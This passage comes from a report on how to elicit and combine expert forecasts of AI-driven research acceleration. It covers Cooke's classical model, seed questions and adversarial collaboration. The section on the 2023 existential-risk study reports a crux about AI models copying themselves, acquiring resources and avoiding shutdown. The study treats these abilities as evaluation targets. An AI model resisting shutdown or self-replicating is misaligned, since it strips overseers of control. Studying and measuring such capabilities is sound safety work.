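An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. *D* is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. The statistical accuracy score is a p-value, the probability that an expert with correct quantiles would get a *D* at least this large by bad luck. With enough seed questions, the organiser can read it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means bad luck is a very unlikely explanation for the expert's misses.

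Experts can be statistically accurate and still give ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the organiser sets a background range. It covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, plus a margin at each end, usually 10% of the range. If *rᵢ* is the share of the background range that bin *i* takes up, then

informativeness = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*rᵢ*),

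averaged over the questions. Suppose the background range is 0 to 100 hours. Quantiles of 20, 40 and 60 hours score 0.56, and quantiles of 30, 40 and 50 hours score 1.15, so halving the width of the range roughly doubles the score. For quantities that grow by doubling, such as time horizons, the organiser can measure the bins on a logarithmic scale.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores if their statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. With a cut-off and many seed questions, experts can expect the best score only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not determine where the cut-off should be, so the organiser tries different values and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. This often leaves even good experts with no weight, when a smaller group already covers what they would have added.

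Finally, the organiser turns each expert's quantiles into a full probability distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each bin. If expert *e* has weight *wₑ* and distribution *fₑ*, the combined distribution is

*f* = Σ *wₑfₑ* / Σ *wₑ*.

In a common variant, the organiser weights experts separately for each question, using their informativeness on that question. Experts then count for less wherever they give unusually wide ranges.

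### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose Lena and Omar answer ten seed questions. The table shows how many of the true answers fall in each of their bins.

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | *D* | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Lena | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Omar | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 17.3 | 0.0006 |

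Lena's 90% ranges miss two answers out of ten, one more than expected, which could easily be bad luck. Omar's ranges miss five, and all five ranges are too low. Those five misses add 2 × 10 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), or 23, to Omar's *D*, and the other bins subtract about 6. If Omar's quantiles were correct, five or more answers out of ten would exceed their 95% quantiles about once in 16,000 attempts.

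The score drops faster with each extra surprise. The next table covers the case where no answers fall below the 5% quantile and the answers that aren't surprises are split as evenly as possible between the middle bins.

| Answers above the 95% quantile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 0.0006 |

Narrow ranges cannot make up for low statistical accuracy. Suppose Omar's average informativeness is 1.8, three times Lena's 0.6. Lena's combined score is 0.83 × 0.6, or about 0.5, and Omar's is 0.0006 × 1.8, or about 0.001. Omar gets 0.2% of the weight, or none if the cut-off is above 0.0006. Very wide ranges do not get the top score for statistical accuracy either. An expert whose ranges contained every answer, with five in each middle bin, would score 0.55.

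Small differences between scores mean little. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, acknowledge that the chi-square approximation is not very good with few seed questions and can detect only large differences between experts. An organiser should therefore not read much into a difference between 0.83 and 0.55, but can take one between 0.83 and 0.0006 seriously.

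### Why averaging quantiles misleads

Good weights do not help much if the organiser averages the limits of the experts' ranges instead of their distributions, a problem described in the section on IDEA. Suppose one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. Averaging their 5% quantiles and their 95% quantiles produces a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each original range, as if the experts had agreed. Averaging their distributions gives a range of roughly 0 to 11, with most of the probability near the two ends.

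The difference comes from how each method treats the distance between the experts. If their distributions have means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the equally weighted average of the distributions has a variance of

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4.

The second term is 25 in this example. If both distributions are bell curves, the combined standard deviation is about 5, compared with 0.3 for each expert. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that averaging the quantiles leaves out the second term. The averaged range would be just as narrow if the second expert had said 100 to 101. This method therefore removes the distance between the experts, which is the most important thing to report when they disagree about an intelligence explosion.

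Averaging experts' quantiles is a common mistake, and some statisticians recommend it. In 28 of the 49 studies, averaged quantiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. Averaged distributions fell below 0.05 in only two studies with equal weights and three with performance weights, which are based on experts' answers to seed questions.

Averaging only the experts' medians can mislead too. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200.

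If experts' ranges do not overlap at all, the organiser should not rush to combine them by any method. In *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) say that they would normally go back to the experts when they find such "two schools of thought", because the question may be ambiguous or the experts may know different things.

### Whether performance weights improve forecasts

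Performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of 33 studies, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017). This is weak evidence for performance weights, because the organisers had used the same questions to set the weights.

Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and tested it by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and evaluating them on the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach on larger sets of studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the set to 40.

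Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts fit the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the organiser removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast gives tails only 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%, or 32%. The organiser then tests this forecast on the removed toss, which came up tails. Removing one of the heads lowers the forecast for heads to 32% in the same way. The objection is sound, but it only makes Clemen's result weaker evidence against the method, not evidence in its favour.

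Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten seed questions. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later added 16 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42 of the 49. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about once in 5.5 million attempts. Cooke co-wrote both papers, but the data are public, so critics can check the results.

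The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, performance weights had an average statistical accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. In the earlier set of studies, performance weights were about twice as informative. Giving up some statistical accuracy for narrower ranges is reasonable for many decisions, but it is less attractive to a government that mainly wants to avoid being surprised by rapid acceleration, because a narrower range leaves less room for extreme outcomes.

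Cooke and colleagues also compared single best forecasts on 570 seed questions. They report that the medians of performance-weighted distributions were 65% closer to the truth than the average of the experts' medians, and that the medians of equally weighted distributions were 46% closer, meaning that averaging medians typically produced errors 1.65 and 1.46 times as large. Most of the improvement therefore comes from averaging distributions instead of medians, which needs no seed questions. Performance weighting reduces the error by a further factor of only 1.13 (1.65/1.46), and the comparison favours it because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them.

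### The scrambled-panel test

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. If one expert scored well because the others were tired or distracted that day, the scores would not predict how well that expert answers other questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning the experts' answers to each seed question, so that "scrambled expert 1" might have Lena's answer to the first question and Omar's to the second. They did this 1,000 times for each study and compared the real panel's scores with those of the scrambled panels.

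If the differences between experts were random, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should have been among the top 5% of scrambled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It was in the top 5% in 20 studies, which is strong evidence that some people's ranges are consistently better than others', at least within one set of questions. The researchers estimate that experts might be interchangeable in about a fifth of the studies.

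Nane and Cooke repeated the test with similar results. They also found that some experts' medians were consistently closer to the truth than others', but an expert's average percentage error had almost no correlation with their statistical accuracy. An organiser who relied on the expert with the smallest percentage error in each panel would have got a statistical accuracy of 0.02 or lower in half of the studies.

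They also looked at where the true answers fell within the experts' distributions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in that position, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. This calculation doesn't detect overconfidence in experts who miss high as often as low, so it does not contradict the scrambling test. But it does show that some questions surprised nearly everyone in the same direction, so the choice of seed questions can matter a great deal.

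In the same ice sheet study, the weights were unstable. The panel had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. The tests support the method on average, but they do not validate any particular set of weights.

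Performance weights don't always beat equal weights. In a study of surgical procedures, equal weights did better regardless of how many seed questions were used to set the performance weights. The advantage of performance weights depends largely on whether the panel includes someone who gives very good ranges. Performance weights had about 2.1 times the combined score of equal weights in studies where the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times in the others.

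### What could serve as a seed question for AI research

A good seed question for this panel has a definite answer that the experts do not know, and answering it well requires some understanding of what speeds up or slows down AI research. Few public numbers meet both conditions.

Benchmark scores are easy to find, so they could serve as answers to seed questions. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast measures of AI progress for the end of that year, including the best score on METR's RE-Bench research engineering tasks. An organiser could reuse the format with new deadlines. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Seed questions like these might still show who is overconfident, but they would hardly change the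 relative weights of the two camps.

The choice of benchmarks can also favour one side. AI Futures Project, several of whose staff expect very fast progress, reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that three of its staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters. They did particularly well on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, where AI improved faster than most people had forecast. They did worst on RE-Bench and the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where they had expected more progress than there was. An organiser who used mostly hacking questions would give these forecasters more weight than one who used mostly research engineering questions, which are closer to the subject.

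METR's time horizons are even closer to what the experts dispute, but they provide few independent seed questions. Asking for forecasts for three models released in the same half-year is nearly the same as asking one question three times, and a change in METR's tests can affect all three results.

Seed questions about company revenue have clear answers and resolve every few months, but they mostly test whether someone understands customers and prices. Revenue could double because businesses adopt last year's models, with no change in the pace of research. Measures of automation have a similar problem. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, AI might take over more research tasks just to keep progress at its current pace. A forecaster could therefore predict the share of automated work perfectly and still be wrong about acceleration.

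Unpublished experimental results are the most promising source of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues recommend looking for measurements that have been made but not yet published, and note that organisers often spend more time agreeing on seed questions than creating them. Parry, Williams and colleagues provide a template from biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results of a randomised trial that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work.

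For AI research, the organiser could ask about the time savings and chip waiting times suggested in the section on choosing the panel, if a company has measured them but not published them. *TasteVal*, the test of how well AI systems choose experiments, found that the multiplier on the value of experimental computing power had doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-5.2 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 8.8). The organiser could also ask panellists for quantiles for the multiplier of a model that nobody has tested yet.

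Most of the best data belongs to AI companies, so the organiser would need their help. A company that chose which results to share might pick only the impressive ones, which would favour optimists. A fairer method would be for the company to list all its recent experiments and let the organiser draw from the list at random. The company's employees should skip those questions, because they may know the answers. The organiser can then calculate everyone's statistical accuracy as if they had all answered the same, smaller number of questions, as Cooke's software does.

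### Whether one surprising year would reward optimists by luck

The statistical accuracy score assumes that seed questions are independent, so a surprise on one does not make a surprise on another more likely. Questions about AI progress often violate this assumption. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. An expert who did not foresee reasoning models could have been wrong about all three for the same reason.

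Suppose Lena is an optimist, Omar is cautious, and their ten seed questions are all about benchmarks in the same year. Progress turns out to be fast, so Lena scores 0.83 and Omar scores 0.0006, as in the earlier table. If they are equally informative, Lena gets more than 99.9% of the weight. If progress had been slow, five answers might have fallen below Lena's 5% quantiles, and Omar might have received nearly all the weight. The weights therefore depend almost entirely on how fast progress was in that one year.

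The ratio of their scores is about 1,400 to one because the formula counts one surprise as five. The evidence is much weaker than that. If Lena had given a fast year a 60% chance and Omar 20%, the fast year would favour Lena by three to one.

A rough correction is to reduce *N*. Ten questions whose surprises have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones, by the formula from the section on groupthink. Setting *N* to 3 and keeping the shares the same gives very different scores.

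| | Lena | Omar | Omar's weight if equally informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent questions | 0.83 | 0.0006 | 0.07% |
| Ten questions worth three | 0.97 | 0.16 | 14% |

Omar still loses most of the weight but now keeps some influence on the forecast. Nobody knows the true correlation, so the organiser should show the result for several values.

The scrambled-panel test can rule out random differences that change from question to question, but it would not detect this kind of luck. If one event decides all ten questions, Lena's answers will be consistently better than Omar's, and the test would make that advantage look like lasting skill.

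It is safer to choose seed questions from different years whose answers have different causes. An organiser might use two benchmarks, two questions about chips, two randomised trials and some obscure facts about research in earlier years, when progress was slower. People who always expect fast progress would ideally do badly on at least a few of the questions. The organiser can then remove all the questions with a shared cause, such as reasoning models, and recalculate the weights and the forecast. If the forecast changes a lot, it depends heavily on that one cause.

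### From seed questions to an unprecedented acceleration

Even when the seed questions are well chosen, experts who answer them well may not be better at forecasting a threefold acceleration. Tests of the classical model do not settle this, because organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about. The tests show only that success on some seed questions predicts success on others in the same study.

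The assumption is most plausible for overconfidence. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time on questions about AI research, there is little reason to trust that expert's narrow range for acceleration. The assumption is much less plausible for experts' causal models. People who expect chips to hold research back can forecast the near future as well as people who expect an explosion, as the section on choosing the panel showed for benchmarks. Their weights will then be about equal, even if their forecasts of acceleration are far apart.

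The 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute included a simpler comparison of this kind. Participants answered general knowledge questions with probabilities, and the organisers compared the forecasts of people who did well and people who did badly. METR's summary mentions the comparison but includes no conclusion from it.

The pilot could not have shown much, because with 18 participants a correlation between accuracy and forecasts would have to be about 0.47 or higher to be statistically significant. The superforecasters, who had earned that title by forecasting accurately, gave lower probabilities of acceleration than the experts, so a link between accuracy and scepticism might only reflect the difference between the two groups. Analysing each group separately would avoid this problem but leave only eight or ten people in each analysis. The questions also had nothing to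 do with AI, so they would have tested whether people know the limits of their general knowledge. Cooke's model avoids this by using questions from the experts' own field.

There is a technical difficulty as well. The pilot asked for the probability of a threefold acceleration, but the classical model scores quantiles. The organiser could ask instead how many times faster effective compute will grow than it did from 2018 to 2024, and read the probability of 3 or more from the combined distribution. That can go badly wrong at the top of the range. Suppose the lowest number that any expert gives is 0.5 and the highest is 2.5. With a 10% margin, the background range ends at 2.7, so the combined forecast gives a threefold acceleration no chance at all, even if some experts think it has a 4% chance. The organiser should therefore also ask for the probability directly. (The section on combining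 and reporting a split panel covers how to combine such answers.)

### Using the weights on a divided panel

The classical model does not reduce any of the four kinds of disagreement, because it changes how much influence Lena and Omar have without changing what they believe. Preparing the questions may still help with disagreements about meanings, because an organiser who has to find seed questions with measurable answers will notice when a question is vague.

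A study needs at least four experts and usually about ten seed questions, though the 49 studies used between 7 and 21. For AI research it would be wise to use more than ten, since some will overlap. Experts should answer them privately and learn the results only after finishing all of them. Otherwise they might widen their ranges after a few misses, and the early and late answers would no longer measure the same thing. Cooke and colleagues recommend interviews or a supervised meeting in which experts discuss the questions and then answer alone, and they advise against simply mailing out a questionnaire.

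The organiser should fix the list of seed questions and the rule for setting the cut-off before looking at anyone's forecast of acceleration. The report should then give the equally weighted forecast next to the performance-weighted one, and state how much weight went to people who expect rapid acceleration and to those who don't. Suppose the equally weighted panel gives acceleration a 25% chance and the performance-weighted panel gives it 45%. The increase deserves some attention if it comes from dropping three sceptics who were overconfident about many different things, but very little if it comes from one optimist who answered seed questions about last year's benchmarks well.

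Colson and Cooke suggest using equal weights when performance weights beat them on the seed questions used to set the weights but not on questions held back for testing. For a forecast of automated AI research, equal weights are the better default until someone shows that a set of seed questions can distinguish experts who understand what limits research from those whose forecasts were right for a single year.

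## Adversarial collaboration: opponents look for the evidence that would change their minds

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on tests and on what each result would mean. Unlike Cooke's model, the method is meant to change what experts believe. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

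### How opponents design a test together

Kahneman, Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig published an early adversarial collaboration in 2001. Kahneman's research had shown that, after reading about an outspoken woman named Linda, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error came from the form and wording of the question, and would disappear if people estimated how many women like Linda fit each description. Kahneman expected it to persist under some of Hertwig's wordings. The two agreed on the experiments, and Mellers acted as referee. Kahneman and Hertwig still interpreted some of the results differently, and they included both interpretations in the paper.

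The method usually has four steps:

1. Each side states the other's view until the other side accepts the statement as fair.
2. Both sides agree on the tests and write down their predictions before anyone sees the results.
3. A neutral referee runs the process and settles disputes about procedure.
4. The two sides publish the results together, including what they still disagree about.

Bowes and colleagues (2025) followed this pattern in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, which tested three rival hypotheses about how people's political views relate to their willingness to change their beliefs in response to evidence. They registered their plans for the two studies (6,181 participants in total) before collecting the data.

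Even a well-run test often leaves people's beliefs unchanged. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Few abandoned their original theory, but many better understood when each side was right.

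It is also hard to find a test that matters to both sides. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between rival theories of consciousness. To get a prediction from every theory, researchers may settle for a test of something peripheral. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make any prediction, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction and lose little if it fails. Most benchmark scores would have the same weakness in a dispute about acceleration, for the reasons given in the section on choosing the panel.

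### The 2023 study of existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method in April and May 2023, after its 2022 tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart on AI. The study was about existential risk, not the automation of research, so its numbers are not direct evidence about acceleration. It is still a useful test of what happens when people who disagree sharply about AI spend weeks looking for cruxes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives a full account, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025) is a shorter version.

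The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group had 11 AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

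For eight weeks the participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The sceptics read essays that made the case for concern and questioned experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no similar programme for the concerned group. That group spent a median of 31 hours on the project, compared with 80 for the sceptics.

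| Probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptical group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Those three might well have lowered their forecasts without talking to any sceptics.

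### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible reasons for the gap. The simplest was that **the two groups had not understood each other**. Some readers of the earlier tournament had suspected this because its participants had to cover a dozen other subjects and had little time for AI. In a survey at the end of the 2023 study, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched the opponents' own. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation. However, people can repeat an argument without grasping its force, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

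The groups might also have had different expectations about the next few years. If so, assuming that some event would happen by 2030 should have brought their forecasts closer together. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of another four. No question about events up to 2030 explained more than a small part of the gap.

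There was much more support for **different expectations about the distant future**. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. When the question covered the next thousand years and included very bad outcomes short of collapse, the medians were 30% and 40%. So part of the large gap between the groups came from the deadline and the definition of a catastrophe. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary shared most of the concerned group's views, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

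Finally, the groups had **different views of how the world works**. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely unfold as predicted. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and had more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something much more intelligent.

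### How to measure the value of a crux

A good crux needs a realistic chance of resolving either way, and its answer has to change someone's forecast on the main question. Rosenberg and colleagues combined both requirements in a measure called the value of information, which is how much someone expects to learn about the main question from the answer to the crux.

Suppose someone's probability of the main event is *u*. They think the crux has a chance *c* of happening, and would change their probability to *u*₁ if it did and *u*₀ if it did not. A standard measure of the distance between a new probability *p* and an old one *q* is

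*K*(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The value of information is the average distance, weighted by how likely each answer is:

value of information = *c* × *K*(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × *K*(*u*₀, *u*).

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance. The participant's forecast would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The distances between these two forecasts and the original 25% are 0.123 and 0.0057, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029.

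For comparison, the most informative question possible would be the main question itself, answered by an infallible oracle. Its value for someone whose forecast is 25% is 0.562, so the crux has about 5% of the oracle's value. For at least half of the concerned participants, the best question in the study was about that good or better.

The same crux looks more useful when measured in percentage points. The participant has a 20% chance of moving down 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving up 4.7, for an average change of 7.5 points. The oracle's answer would move the forecast by 37.5 points on average, so the crux is 20% as useful. Rosenberg and colleagues preferred the logarithmic version because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than a change from 15% to 18%. An organiser should say which version they use, because the same question can score 5% or 20%.

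A question can teach both sides a lot without bringing them any closer. The **value of discrimination** measures how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, the study's measure of their disagreement is

*D*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* − *b*) × ln[(*a*/(1 − *a*)) / (*b*/(1 − *b*))].

The value of discrimination is today's *D* minus the average *D* after the answer is known. Because the two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, the average is taken using a compromise between their probabilities (the geometric mean of their odds). The value is positive if they should end up closer together and negative if they should end up further apart.

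One question with a strongly negative value was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Both groups thought this unlikely. If it doesn't happen, the concerned group will become more worried and the gap between the groups will widen.

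### Why the best shared crux closed only 5% of the gap

The strongest shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with the pair with the median result, whom they call Yael and Blake.

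| Probability of catastrophe | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 |

Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, so a compromise between the two is about 22%. Using that probability, the average gap once the answer is known is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

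On this crux, Yael and Blake would move in the same direction rather than toward each other, but by very different amounts. A "yes" would push them further apart, because Yael would react much more strongly. The expected narrowing comes entirely from a "no", which would make Yael a little less worried.

There is also a limit to how much a confident sceptic can expect to change their mind, because today's forecast must equal the average of their possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance can put at most a 10% chance on ever raising that forecast to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly points out that if two groups agreed that some question would probably settle their dispute, they would already disagree less.

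The groups were also unsure about different things. The only top crux they shared was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group cared most about alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technology and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

METR's 2026 results do not settle the crux. A "yes" requires a model that can copy itself, obtain resources and resist shutdown in realistic conditions, and neither METR's time horizons nor its work at Anthropic shows whether a model can do all three. The crux cannot resolve "no" before its deadline at the end of 2030, so Yael has no reason yet to lower her forecast.

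Another of the study's questions has very probably resolved yes. It asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous problems in mathematics, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 should count, because the rules require only that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. The question was a poor crux, however, because both groups had expected a yes to barely change their estimates of the risk. Their median estimates given a yes were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, almost the same as their final forecasts.

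### Why the two sides did not converge

The study's outcome could mean that participants reasoned towards the conclusions they preferred, a possibility Rosenberg and colleagues mention but did not test. Each group said it would learn most from its own peers changing their minds. This could be a sign of loyalty, but the researchers think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind by people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence.

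**Different starting assumptions** alone can explain a large gap, even between people who reason perfectly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with identical assumptions and know each other's probabilities cannot disagree, but notes that identical assumptions are unrealistic. Suppose two people start at 0.1% and 25%, and then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, they should move to about 1% and 77%, which widens the gap from 25 points to 76. To move from 0.1% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence more than 300 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not.

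**Too little time** seems a weaker explanation, since most participants put in dozens of hours and could explain their opponents' arguments. But the study had no comparison group that spent longer or met in person. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether a smaller group with research assistants, or one that spent more time together, would do better.

**The cruxes may also have come too early**. Events before 2030 can reveal only so much about a risk that runs to 2100, particularly to people who expect most of the danger after that date. The cruxes also depended on participants' forecasts of what would change their minds, and people may not be good at predicting this. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would put the risk at 37%. After about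 an hour, the median was 17%, so the same event had gone from raising the group's forecast to lowering it. The concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts within weeks because of attention from policymakers.

Different starting assumptions explain the results best, because they fit both the accurate summaries and the small changes in the forecasts. The two sides could therefore disagree without either being careless or dishonest. One side's forecasts could still be far more accurate, but the study provides no way to tell which. Each group also had only 11 people, all chosen because they disagreed, so the medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

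Distance is a much smaller problem for automated AI research. A collaboration could use cruxes that resolve in 2027 and 2028 to learn about an acceleration that might happen by 2031, so the evidence would be closer in both time and subject to what the experts disagree about.

### What the authors of AI 2027 and their critics agree on

Two of the best-known views of AI's future appeared in April 2025: *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, and *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to build up gradually, like those of earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* traces the main disagreement to recursive self-improvement. The project expects it to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

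Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. After several debates, the two sides nevertheless wrote a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI would have at least as large an economic impact as the internet, but might still fail at some routine tasks in 2029. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to make AI reliably follow human intentions.

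Their policy proposals overlapped even more. Kapoor and colleagues want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, to make developers more open and have outsiders audit them, and to help governments track what companies are doing. They would also prevent recursive self-improvement that nobody is monitoring. One side can support this last measure because it expects such self-improvement soon, while the other can see it as a precaution with little downside.

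A joint statement like this completes the first and last steps of an adversarial collaboration but leaves out the test. It shows policymakers what they can do before the dispute ends, but gives neither side a reason to change its forecast. Narayanan has come close to naming a crux. According to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That condition has no threshold and no judge, so the two sides could reach opposite conclusions about the AI agents of late 2026. It would make a good crux if they agreed on a list of tasks, a success rate and someone to run the test.

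### Using AI to organise the dispute and draft tests

Much of the work in an adversarial collaboration is finding out exactly what the two sides disagree about. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used language models for this in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). People tend to overestimate how many of the faces in a display belong to a minority, and the researchers disagreed about whether people overestimate more when that group is also a minority in their own community.

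The models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and suggested experiments. People from both sides improved the designs and ran two experiments that varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. Participants did overestimate more when the group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two sides' levels of confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together.

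Mellers and colleagues did not compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so AI may have saved time without making agreement any more likely. The dispute was also unusually easy to test because the researchers could vary both factors themselves, whereas no experiment can vary whether an intelligence explosion happens.

AI could still help with a dispute about automated research by listing every claim in long reports on which two experts differ. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, suggests a useful way to sort the list, into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. Only the factual and causal premises can be tested. Mellers and colleagues also see a role for AI as an impartial observer, but that role is harder to accept when the model's developer has a stake in the dispute, so both sides should approve the list.

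### A collaboration on automated AI research

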